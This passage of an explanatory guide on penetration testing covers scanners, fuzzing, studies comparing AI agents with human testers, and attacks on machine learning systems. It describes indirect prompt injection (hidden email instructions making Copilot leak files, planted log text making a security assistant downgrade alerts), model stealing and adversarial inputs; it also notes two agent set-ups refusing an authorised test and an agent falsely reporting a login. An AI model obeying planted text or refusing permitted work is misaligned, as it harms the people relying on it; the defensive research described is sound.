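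The testers then work out which weaknesses the site might have. They look up the site's programs and versions in public databases of known flaws, which a scanner can do automatically, and draw on their own experience. Working by hand is much slower, but people can spot new or obscure weaknesses that scanners miss. The shop's site might have several kinds of weakness.

| Class of weakness | What it could look like in the shop |
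|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | A test page left over from installation is open to the public |
| Database injection | The database runs part of a visitor's search text as a command |
| Cross-site scripting | Code hidden in a product review runs in the browser of everyone who reads it |
| Buffer overflow | A program accepts more input than it has room for, and the excess overwrites its memory |
| Broken access control | A customer who changes the order number in the web address sees someone else's order |
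| Logic flaw | The checkout accepts the same discount code several times on one order |

In the attack phase, the testers try to exploit the weaknesses on their list. A successful attack often gives only limited access at first, but the testers learn more about the target from it. For example, they might use the search box to read part of the shop's database and find a staff member's login details. Those details let them into the administration pages, which have forms that customers never see. The testers then go back to the discovery phase to examine the new pages. The guide's diagram shows this as an arrow from attack back to discovery. Testers may repeat the loop several times, for instance by using one machine to reach others that are not visible from the internet.

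The loop lets testers combine weaknesses, but it also takes time. Time spent on the administration pages leaves less for the checkout, so two competent teams can follow different leads and submit quite different reports.

Reporting runs alongside the other three phases. The testers may update the shop's administrators as they go, and they write a final report at the end. Penetration tests are expensive and risky, so the guide suggests that one a year may be enough if the organisation also runs regular scans.

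### Confirming a suspected weakness

A vulnerability scanner infers weaknesses from outward signs, which are often ambiguous. If the shop's web server reports an old version number, the scanner may list every known flaw in that version. But the hosting company may have fixed a flaw without changing the number, or the shop may have switched off the feature that contains it. This is one reason scans produce so many false alarms, or false positives.

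Testers confirm a weakness by exploiting it. If the exploit might damage a live system, they may stop after checking that all the conditions for the attack are present. The client then knows that the weakness is probably real, but not what an attacker could do with it. The testers also have to merge duplicate findings, because one mistake in a website's code can produce warnings on dozens of pages.

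### What web scanners can detect

Some scanners look for flaws in a website's own code that no database of known flaws would list. As Doupé, Cova and Vigna explain in *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (2010), such a scanner has three parts. A crawler follows links to find the site's pages and the places that accept input. An attack module sends each of these places values likely to trigger particular kinds of flaw. An analysis module then checks the responses for signs of a flaw, such as a database error message or an unusually slow reply.

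Doupé and colleagues built a photo-selling website called WackoPicko, planted 16 vulnerabilities in it and ran eleven scanners against it, eight commercial and three open source. Each scanner ran three times, first with only the site's address, then with a username and password as well, and finally after a person had browsed to each vulnerable page while the scanner recorded the visits.

All eleven scanners missed the same eight of the 16 vulnerabilities in all three attempts. They all found a simple cross-site scripting flaw on the search page, at least when given help. A group of students with average security skills found 15 of the 16 vulnerabilities.

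Some failures were due to crawling. A scanner had to create an account to find one flaw and upload a picture to find another. Only five of the eleven scanners created accounts, and only two uploaded pictures, after a person had shown them how. None detected either flaw. Doupé and colleagues consider crawling as important as the attacks themselves, since a scanner can't find a flaw on a page it can't reach.

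Scanners missed other flaws because finding them required an understanding of what the site was for. WackoPicko let customers apply the same coupon repeatedly until their order cost nothing. A person can see that this is wrong, but nothing in the site's responses looks like an error. One scanner even logged in to the administrator's account with an obvious password and didn't report it, apparently because it could not detect that the login had worked.

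The number of false alarms ranged from none for one scanner to 317 in a single run for another. Most were about supposed leaks of the server's file locations. In some cases, the scanner had entered a file name in the site's guestbook itself, then found it on the page and reported a leak. In others, it mistook ordinary link addresses for file locations.

Price was a poor guide to a scanner's quality. Doupé and colleagues scored each scanner by how hard the flaws it found were to detect, a measure they admit is subjective. Burp, at about $190, got the same score as Webinspect, which cost between $6,000 and $30,000 and raised by far the most false alarms.

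Those products are long out of date, but false alarms remained a problem. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) ran two scanners on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code. ZAP, a free scanner from OWASP, raised 550 alerts, of which 28 were false. A commercial scanner raised 2,862, of which 2,597 were false. A single rule produced 2,484 of these false alerts, so adjusting the scanner to the site would have removed most of them.

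The two scanners together raised 787 true alerts, but these covered only 23 separate vulnerabilities. A client therefore can't tell much from the length of a raw scan report.

### What fuzzing can detect

Fuzzing means feeding a program random or mutated input to see whether it fails. A fuzzer makes mutated input by changing parts of a valid file or message. The simplest fuzzers need no information about the program, whereas a web scanner sends input designed to trigger known kinds of flaw.

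The best-known early study is *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989). Miller, Fredriksen and So recount that it began when one of them was working from home over a telephone line during a storm. The rain affected the line, producing stray characters that crashed ordinary programs.

A program called fuzz generated streams of up to 100,000 random characters as input for 88 standard utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs. The tests covered seven versions of the UNIX operating system, but included only a single utility on one of them. On the other six, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. Some of these versions had already gone through commercial product testing. One of the bugs came from the same programming practice that had created a security hole for the Internet worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988.

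Miller and colleagues counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung, and did not check whether its output was correct. Fuzzing this way takes little effort and is easy to automate, but it misses faults that don't make the program crash or hang. If the shoe shop's website shows a customer someone else's order, the page loads normally and a fuzzer that looks for crashes finds no fault.

A crash is much stronger evidence of a weakness than a scanner's alert. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code*, point out that fuzzers don't produce false positives, because every failure they observe indicates a real weakness in the software. They add that static analysers, which examine code without running it, raise false alarms but can get through a large program in less than an hour, while fuzzers need several hours to have a good chance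 of finding anything. A tester who finds a crash still has to work out whether an attacker could use it to do more than stop the program.

The Wisconsin group repeated its tests in 1995. According to *Classic Fuzz Command Line*, a textbook chapter about the studies, the group had by then published its tools, its test inputs and suggested fixes for the bugs. In *Fuzz Revisited*, Miller, Koski and colleagues report that every system they could compare had become noticeably more reliable but still had a significant failure rate. They could not crash any of the network services they tested. That is reassuring for security, because outsiders can reach network services directly, whereas a bug in a text editor usually matters only if an attacker can get someone to open a harmful file.

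### Different methods find different flaws

Reading the source code and attacking from outside can find very different vulnerabilities, even in a small website. *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (Finifter and Wagner, 2011) compared the two methods on nine versions of the same web application, a site where people take a personality test and look for others to contact. Nine professional teams had each built one version in 30 hours for a programming contest. Finifter read the source code of every version, taking 99 to 256 minutes for each, and confirmed each suspected flaw by writing an exploit. The researchers also ran a newer version of Burp, the inexpensive scanner from the earlier tests, and checked its findings by hand.

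Finifter found 71 vulnerabilities by reading the code, and Burp found 39. Only 19 of the 91 vulnerabilities were on both lists. Eighteen of those 19 were in one version, which had no protection against cross-site scripting. In the other eight versions, the two methods together found 58 vulnerabilities, with only one in common.

The code review was better at finding ways to bypass logins and permission checks. It also found every case in which a whole site lacked some protection, such as secure password storage, while Burp found none. Burp found more database injection flaws and more of the cross-site scripting flaws in which a site immediately sends a visitor's input back.

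Burp also found 20 vulnerabilities that Finifter had missed. He had found flaws similar to eight of them elsewhere in the same version, so he probably knew what to look for but overlooked these eight. Another eight were in ready-made framework code that he had not read. Finifter and Wagner conclude that the methods complement each other and that adding a scan to a code review costs relatively little. They tested only one reviewer and one scanner, though, and did not consider how serious each flaw was. A human penetration tester would probably have found some of the access-control flaws that Burp missed.

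Elder and colleagues compared two kinds of manual penetration testing with the two web scanners and two static analysers on OpenMRS. For the first kind of manual testing, they wrote 131 test cases based on an OWASP standard. For the second, 62 students explored the system and tested whatever seemed promising. The hourly rates in the table come from student teams who tried all four methods.

| Method | Uses source code | Vulnerabilities found | More severe | Found by no other method | Average found per hour |
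|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual tests from a written list | No | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory manual tests | No | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Two web scanners | No | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Two static analysers | Yes | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

The four methods found 1,033 different vulnerabilities, but only 30 of these were found by more than one method. The static analysers shared just one with the other methods. Even the three methods that did not use source code overlapped little, sharing only 30 of the 211 vulnerabilities they found.

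This is partly due to how Elder and colleagues counted vulnerabilities. The static analysers listed 233 places where the code did not properly restrict incoming requests, which could let another website send requests in a user's name. The web scanners reported that the whole site lacked protection against such attacks, which counted as one vulnerability. A developer might treat these as largely the same problem, but the researchers counted them as entirely separate. They also rated all 233 as less severe, so the analysers' lead in the table overstates their advantage.

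Exploratory testing found many vulnerabilities partly because many students did it. Each student found only about three on average. But exploratory testing also had the highest hourly rate and found the most severe vulnerabilities. The study that Elder and colleagues set out to replicate had found that automated tools found vulnerabilities much faster than people did. They suspect that the earlier researchers counted every correct alert from a web scanner as a vulnerability, which would have inflated the scanners' rate.

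The written tests found few vulnerabilities but covered the widest range, with at least one in every category that the study could assess from OWASP's list of the ten most critical web risks. A company that can afford only one method therefore has to choose between breadth and the number of severe flaws it is likely to find. Elder's dissertation (2024) reports that using more techniques can improve results, but that practitioners often consider a lower baseline sufficient. These totals don't show how many flaws all the methods missed, which the later section on reading a clean result discusses.

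### AI agents against professional testers

AI agents can now do much of a human tester's work. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it run commands and act on the results over many steps. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had agents and ten professionals test the same live university network of about 8,000 machines.

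The researchers paid the professionals $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. The professionals had an ordinary student's account, so this was a grey-box test. The researchers also tried six existing agent set-ups and two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other models, which can work in parallel, and a separate module checks their findings before submitting them. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them. None of the agents went outside the permitted scope.

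Lin and colleagues scored each valid finding for its severity and the technical skill it required, with a penalty for weaknesses that a tester had verified but not exploited. The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of the 11 findings it submitted were valid. The researchers designed both ARTEMIS and the scoring system, but the result does not depend heavily on their formula. ARTEMIS would also have come second on severity alone, and third on the number of valid findings.

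The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour to run, about the same as a professional, whose pay the researchers put at about $60 an hour. The researchers emphasise that ARTEMIS could run for $18 an hour, but that was the weaker version, which beat half of the professionals and had only six valid findings out of 11.

The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5, the OpenAI model used in the weaker version of ARTEMIS, beat only two professionals when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and none in a research agent called CyAgent. Two other set-ups refused the task and a third stalled early, so all three found nothing. On Cybench, a set of self-contained security puzzles, GPT-5 had done about equally well in ARTEMIS and CyAgent. Results on such puzzles may therefore be a poor predictor of how a complete agent will perform on a large network.

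People and agents also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a remote-access device's web page. ARTEMIS had trouble with the graphical interface, reported lesser flaws in the device and moved on. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals managed to break into. The professionals gave up because modern browsers could not open the server's page, which used outdated encryption, but ARTEMIS connected from the command line.

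The professionals' findings varied a lot too. Together they found 49 different vulnerabilities. Most of the professionals found the same two, but most of the other vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two people. The findings varied partly because the network was large, and this variation means hiring a second tester could have been worth more than it might seem.

ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals. In one case, it reported logging in with a default password because the server returned the standard code for success. The server had sent it back to the login page, which anyone looking at the screen would have noticed. When the researchers gave the weaker version hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found each at least once. They conclude that its main difficulty was recognising where to look, rather than carrying out the attack.

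The study's conditions differed from those of an ordinary penetration test. Such tests usually last one or two weeks, which would give people more time to follow up what they found. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious activity they would normally block, so the study does not show whether the agents could have avoided detection. The sample was also too small for reliable statistical tests.

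By late 2026 the models in this study were well out of date. One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5, and the other used a mix of models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the incidents described in the previous section, newer models broke into real organisations' systems without anyone guiding them. The study therefore probably understates what current agents can do. Lin and colleagues also expected the trouble with graphical interfaces to shrink as models got better at using computers.

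## What carries over from software to machine learning systems

Security testers developed their methods for software that programmers write, but a machine learning model gets its behaviour from data. Specialists disagree about whether attacking a model is penetration testing. Some see it as a branch of security testing. Others think that AI flaws need their own institutions, or that the debate is based on too narrow a view of red teaming.

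### One discipline or two

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and its Software Engineering Institute, argues most directly for treating security testing of software and of AI as a single discipline. It calls AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of security red teaming. Most AI products, it points out, consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and attackers go for the weakest part. Someone who wants the shoe shop's customer records might manipulate the chatbot or might just as well use the search box. A team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, therefore imitates a real attacker poorly.

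Security testers also have established rules of engagement, threat models, disclosure procedures and tools, which Sinha and colleagues find lacking or immature in AI. They expect extending these to require fewer resources than starting again, and point out that security testing has already adapted to the internet and cloud computing. In *AI Red Teaming*, the American cybersecurity agency CISA similarly treats red teaming as part of testing and evaluation, and advises AI specialists to build on four decades of experience with software.

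To support their case, Sinha and colleagues compare 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on security red teaming. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported pre-engagement work (such as agreeing on rules with the system's owner), scanning, vulnerability analysis or attacks on ordinary software. The security papers covered the stages of a test better, but none described an attack on an AI component.

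Published papers are an imperfect record of practice, because companies keep much of their testing private and a researcher who attacks a model on their own computer has no client to agree rules with. The comparison shows that the two groups write about different things, but it doesn't show that they can't do each other's work. *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes government-run exercises against AI companies, makes the stronger claim that security red teams typically lack expertise in attacking models, while machine learning specialists may lack the operational skills of a state's hackers.

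*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) sets out the opposing view, that AI flaws differ in kind from software flaws. The usual definition of a vulnerability requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that secrets leak, data become unreliable or a service stops working. A chatbot that gives worse advice to customers with foreign names may cause none of these harms. People also expect models to make some mistakes, so showing that a model has a flaw can require statistics.

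Existing institutions have treated flaws in machine learning systems inconsistently. CVE, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities, has an entry for a weakness in Proofpoint's email filter that could help attackers build a copy of its model. When researchers found a way past Cylance's malware detector, the coordination centre CERT published a notice, but the flaw did not get a CVE entry. Cattell and colleagues want a separate process for AI flaws, with an independent panel to settle disputes. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope.

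Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ, their vulnerabilities do not, because attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the model or the code. Components that are secure individually can be insecure together, and good controls can secure a system despite weak components, so someone has to test the whole system. This argument is convincing wherever there is an attacker, but it does not address the biased chatbot, which treats customers badly without anyone attacking it. Flaws like that are a large part of the reason for wanting a separate process.

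The two camps have since moved closer together. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting system that accepts every kind of AI flaw and can send a single report to developers, security coordinators and incident databases. Ghosh, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, is one of its lead authors, and two of the others work for CERT at the Software Engineering Institute. The system is meant to connect existing channels, not replace them. Some companies still handle the two kinds of flaw separately. Google's vulnerability programme, for example, covers three of its four categories of prompt attack, but people must report content violations through other channels.

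In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red teaming is much broader than penetration testing. They trace it to Prussian war games and describe it as an exercise in critical thinking that should include managers and lawyers. On this view, before anyone built the shoe shop's chatbot, a red team might have asked whether the shop needed one. They want AI teams to borrow structured methods from security, but consider attacks on models only a small part of red teaming.

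CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports the view that attacking a model with prompts is more like stress-testing software than like security red teaming. This is true of trying odd messages on a model on its own, but using a shop's chatbot to reach the shop's order database is recognisably a penetration test.

### Four differences and their precedents

Developers train a model's behaviour instead of writing it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) repeats a remark that developers "grew" language models rather than "created" them. If the shop's search box passes commands to the database, a programmer can find the line of code responsible, but there may be no such line when the chatbot gives a stranger an unauthorised discount.

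The nearest software parallel to a machine learning model is a closed-source program, whose code outsiders can't read. Black-box testers don't use the code, so the lack of readable code affects them less than it affects code reviewers. But when a tester reports a flaw, the maker of a closed-source program can read the code to find the cause, while a model's developer can't read the weights in the same way.

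A model's replies to the same input can also vary. Ordinary software has a similar problem with race conditions, which are flaws that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order. If two people redeem the same gift voucher at almost the same moment, the shop might accept it twice, and a tester may need many attempts to show this. Programmers can usually remove a race condition once they find it, whereas some of the variation in a chatbot's replies is deliberate.

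Test tools have been slow to account for variation between runs. *AVISE* (2026), a framework for testing AI security, cites research that found most such frameworks for language models treat each run as an isolated event. Testers can then mistake one lucky success for a reliable attack, or one failed attempt for evidence that a defence works.

The third difference is that an attacker can cause harm by giving the system something to read, without breaking into anything. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers at Aim Security had done this to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. They sent an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions, which led Copilot to pull sensitive data out of internal files. Microsoft (2025) lists this technique, called indirect prompt injection, among the AI security vulnerabilities that people report to the company.

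Ordinary software can also fail without a break-in, as when the test website WackoPicko accepted the same coupon more than once. A closer parallel is the confused deputy, a program with special privileges that an attacker tricks into misusing them. Copilot fits this description because it was allowed to read files that the attacker was not.

Prompt injection also resembles SQL injection, because both make a system treat data as instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC article from December 2025, calls this comparison dangerous. Programmers can make a database keep commands and data apart, whereas a language model receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy but may never completely fix prompt injection,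 so David C recommends limiting what a confused model can do.

The fourth difference is that many AI flaws have no patch. Researchers have known for over a decade that small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, but Sinha and colleagues say there has been little progress on preventing this. A small code change often fixes a software flaw, but Cattell and colleagues point out that fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose.

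Computer security has a few flaws that cannot be fully fixed. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors that can expose data a program should not be able to read, and no patch removes all of them. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic, is inherently insecure but too entrenched to replace. For these flaws, the industry blocks known attacks where it can, makes others harder to carry out and adds further layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. Flaws like Spectre are exceptions in computer security, but prompt injection is a risk for any language model that reads text from strangers.

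### Penetration without a break-in

In a conventional test, testers can prove success with a copied file or an administrator's login, but they may have no similar evidence after manipulating a model. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) therefore define penetration more broadly, as inducing an AI system to behave in a way that violates one of its operational objectives, using means that are feasible under a stated threat model.

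An operational objective is an outcome or limit that the system should maintain even under attack. It must be specific enough to test, so "the assistant should be trustworthy" would not qualify. The behaviour can be anything a learned model materially shapes, including a classification, a summary or the use of a tool. An attacker can still penetrate the system by stealing a password, so the new definition includes conventional penetration as a special case.

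Their main example is an AI assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts watch for attacks on an organisation. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up information about threats and recommends a severity rating for each incident. It can't take destructive action without human approval, but it influences which incidents the analysts look at. The objective is that no serious incident should be downgraded, closed or left unescalated without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.

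The attacker has not stolen a password or broken into a server, has no account on the system, and cannot see the assistant's instructions or change its model. But the attacker can choose some of what the assistant reads, because security logs record file names, web addresses and other text that intruders supply. The attacker puts text that looks like an instruction in one of these places, or on a web page the assistant will look up. If the assistant follows the text instead of treating it as evidence, it may rate a real attack as harmless, and the analysts then respond late or not at all.

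To check for this, testers first decide what counts as failure, such as a rating too low to reach an analyst, a summary that omits signs of an intrusion or a recommendation to close the case. They run the alert without the planted text to confirm that the assistant rates it correctly, then add the text and run it again. They repeat the test and record the model version, settings, retrieved documents and result each time.

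The example is hypothetical, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues report no results from such a test. A real test would also need to repeat the runs without the planted text. If the assistant misjudges one alert in ten even without that text, a few downgraded alerts don't show that the attacker caused them.

### When a bad answer is only an error

Allahbakhsh and colleagues count only some wrong or harmful answers as penetration. They distinguish five possible outcomes of a test, illustrated here with the shop's chatbot.

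| Outcome | What the testers found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A feasible attack that violates an objective reliably enough | Text on a supplier's page repeatedly makes the chatbot reveal other customers' orders |
| Conditional penetration | An attack that works only with certain settings or permissions | The same attack works only if the chatbot can search all orders |
| Behavioural susceptibility | An attacker can change the behaviour, but not enough to violate an objective | The text makes the chatbot answer in rhyme |
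| Non-security model failure | Wrong behaviour, but no feasible attack | The chatbot gets the returns deadline wrong |
| No observed penetration | No successful attack in the scenarios tested | The chatbot keeps to its objectives throughout |

Cattell and colleagues make a similar distinction, although they favour a separate process for AI flaws. An email filter's developer learns very little from one spam message that gets past it, and even thousands may require only new training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter. By the standards of both papers, a useful report describes a method that an attacker could reuse.

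Companies and researchers already disagree about which flaws count as vulnerabilities. The security firm TecnetOne reports that the engineer John Russell submitted four issues in Copilot as vulnerabilities, including a prompt injection that exposed the assistant's hidden instructions. Microsoft replied that the four issues didn't meet its criteria for a vulnerability. Under the new definition, exposing the instructions would be only a susceptibility unless keeping them secret was an objective or the exposure led to some other violation.

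The result therefore depends heavily on who writes the objectives. Suppose a tester invents a sad story and the chatbot grants a refund that the shop's policy forbids. This is penetration if the trick works repeatedly and the shop's objectives require staff to approve such refunds, but a susceptibility if the only objective is to protect customers' orders. A shop that wants a clean report could set very few objectives, just as it could narrow the scope of an ordinary test. If it instead required the chatbot always to be accurate, almost any error a tester provoked would count as penetration.

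Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that objectives are partly value judgements, and they leave open how much evidence is enough. They would accept a lower attack success rate as proof when the system can do serious harm. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but two testers could then see the same results and disagree about whether the attack succeeded. The definition also excludes harm that involves no attacker. The biased chatbot would count as a model failure, so Cattell and colleagues would still have reason to want another process for it.

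### The charge of security theatre

Two years before this definition appeared, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI red teaming was too loosely defined to reassure anyone, and that presenting it as an answer to every risk verged on "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

One study examined six exercises: five on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. All six exposed problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three resulted in published examples of the harmful behaviour, and none resulted in a full account of the cost. Crowdworkers and event participants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to focus on harms that were easy to produce. Two of the developers kept testing for six or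 seven months before release.

Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers and found no agreed definition of red teaming. Sixty-nine of the papers dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with behaviour that Feffer and colleagues consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private information.

A developer may fix the problems a test finds before releasing the model, so a release after a bad test is not necessarily theatre. But outsiders often couldn't tell whether the problems had been fixed, because developers gave few details. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may do more in private. They also found that, in every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object mainly to what companies and regulators claim for the tests.

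They propose questions for teams to answer before, during and after a test, such as which version of the model the team will attack, what would count as success, whether the team's resources match a real attacker's and who is responsible for the fixes. Three of the five authors also worked on the 2025 paper by Sinha and colleagues, which recommends borrowing rules of engagement and threat models from security.

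Organisations have answered only some of this criticism. They have published definitions of AI red teaming, but the definitions don't agree. CISA defines it as evaluation by a third party, which would exclude a developer's own team. OWASP's definition, as quoted in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, is a "structured approach to identify vulnerabilities and mitigate risks across AI systems", and doesn't require a third party. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) still finds conflicting views on what red teaming is and when it works.

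For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) studied how organisations do red teaming by interviewing 17 people in China who did it or closely related jobs. More than half had less than a year's experience of the work. Resistance and inertia within organisations made the testing less effective, and some risks to vulnerable users were discovered only after release. Ren and colleagues also warn that red teaming can become a formality when it is hard to tell whether it works. The sample is small and comes from one country, but the findings suggest that publishing better definitions will not be enough if organisations have little interest in what the testers find.

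## Testing models and AI agents from the outside

Testers choose what to send to an AI system, and how to recognise success, based on what they are trying to show. The five aims below come from the classification of attacks in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

| Aim | What the tester sends | What comes back | What counts as success | What the owner learns |
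|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause wrong outputs with altered inputs | Ordinary inputs with small changes | A label, sometimes with a confidence score | The label changes, though a person would see no real difference | How easily someone could slip past a filter or an identity check |
| Copy the model through its interface | Many chosen inputs | Labels, scores or probabilities | A copy that agrees with the original, or exact facts about its inside | What the interface gives away, and how cheaply |
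| Recover training data | The opening of a text, or a record that may have been in the data | A continuation, or signs of unusual confidence | A real record, or a correct judgement that the model trained on it | Whether private data needs more protection |
| Get past misuse safeguards | Requests for forbidden help, often disguised | An answer or a refusal | An answer that would help someone do harm | Which safeguards fail, and on which subjects |
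| Inject instructions | Instructions in a message, web page or document | A reply, and any actions the system takes | The system breaks its operator's rules | What an outsider could do with the system's permissions |

The classification also covers attacks such as tampering with a model's training, which a tester who can only send inputs cannot carry out.

### Altered inputs

Suppose the shoe shop lets customers add photographs to their reviews and uses a classifier to block indecent ones. A tester would make small changes to a blocked picture until the classifier let it through. A tester with white-box access could calculate which changes matter most, but one working from the outside has to learn this from the classifier's answers, which is easier if they include confidence scores.

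Testers can also work on a stand-in for the target model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent images to a target model and trained their own model on those images and the labels the target returned. With full access to their own model, they could work out which changes to an image would fool it. The same altered images usually fooled the target too, because models trained on the same task tend to have similar boundaries between categories.

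The researchers tested commercial services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google that trained a model on a customer's data and then answered queries. They uploaded images of handwritten digits and attacked the resulting models without seeing inside them. MetaMind's model mislabelled 84.24% of the altered digits, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. For Amazon and Google, training the stand-in took only 800 queries. The stand-in could also be less accurate than its target, as the best one for MetaMind read about 81% of ordinary digits correctly, against about 95% for MetaMind's own model.

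These figures show that hiding a model's internal workings does not protect it from this kind of attack, but the task was simple and the researchers had commissioned the models themselves. Two years later, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reported success against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image classifier. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

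An owner who learns of such a weakness can train the model on altered inputs, but this protects mainly against changes of the size used in training. When Papernot and colleagues tried it on a model of their own, the attack's success rate fell to about 1% if the training included changes as large as the attacker's, but was still 39% if the training changes were half that size. This kind of training usually also makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

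Real attackers often use much cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it. The attackers used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images. A tester with limited time should therefore probably try such tricks before anything mathematical.

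### Copying a model

A company that charges for each query to its model loses money if a customer can copy it. An attacker can also study the copy to prepare other attacks without sending the owner further suspicious queries.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied four models behind the paid services of Amazon and BigML. The models were again stand-ins that the researchers had trained in their own accounts. The quickest copy took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the slowest took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The researchers told the affected services about the results in February 2016.

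The services returned precise confidence values with their answers, which made it easy to recover the models' parameters. Logistic regression, one of the models, multiplies each of *d* input values by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. This conversion is reversible, so each probability gives one linear equation in the weights and the constant, and *d* + 1 suitable equations are enough to solve for them.

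Tramèr and colleagues found that the obvious remedy, returning only the label, slowed copying but did not prevent it. Their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries but still produced copies that matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

Large language models are far too big and complicated to copy this way. But Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an outsider could recover the last layer exactly.

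A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix, **W**, to score each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. The width is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens.

Because *h* is smaller than *l*, a tester can find the model's width, *h*, by collecting the full list of scores for many different inputs. The first *h* lists will normally be linearly independent, and every later list will be a linear combination of them, so the width is the number of independent lists. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, this method gave 2,047. The tester can also recover **W** from the same lists, up to an *h* × *h* transformation that can't be determined from the outputs.

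Commercial interfaces did not return full lists of scores. OpenAI's gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to restrict a model's replies to a fixed set of answers. Combining the two features let the researchers reconstruct the missing scores a few at a time.

OpenAI gave permission in advance for tests on five of its models.

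| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. Carlini and colleagues recovered the layer itself only for ada and babbage, and the recovered weights nearly matched the real ones after allowing for the unknown transformation. They did not recover the layer for the other three models, to keep those weights secure. At OpenAI's request they did not publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models, and they deleted all the data from the attack.

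The researchers also told every other company whose service they knew to be vulnerable, including Google, whose PaLM-2 interface had the same weakness. They sent the paper in advance to companies that might be vulnerable to a variant of the attack. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One remedy the researchers suggested was to forbid using both features in the same request, since the attack costs about ten times as much when they can't be combined. Removing the adjustable scores altogether would have been simpler, but legitimate customers used them.

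The two companies learned that features that looked harmless separately could together leak part of a model. The leak was small, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. Another research group discovered the same weakness at about the same time, so the weakness would not have stayed secret for long even if the first paper had been withheld.

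The paper calls these models black boxes, although strictly speaking an interface that returns probabilities gives grey-box access. The researchers could still recover the scores without seeing any probabilities, but their best method for doing so needed about 15 times as many queries.

### Recovering training data

If the shoe shop trained its chatbot further on old customer emails, the chatbot might repeat parts of them to strangers. A tester could attempt training data extraction by sending the beginning of an email and seeing whether the chatbot completes it with someone's real address.

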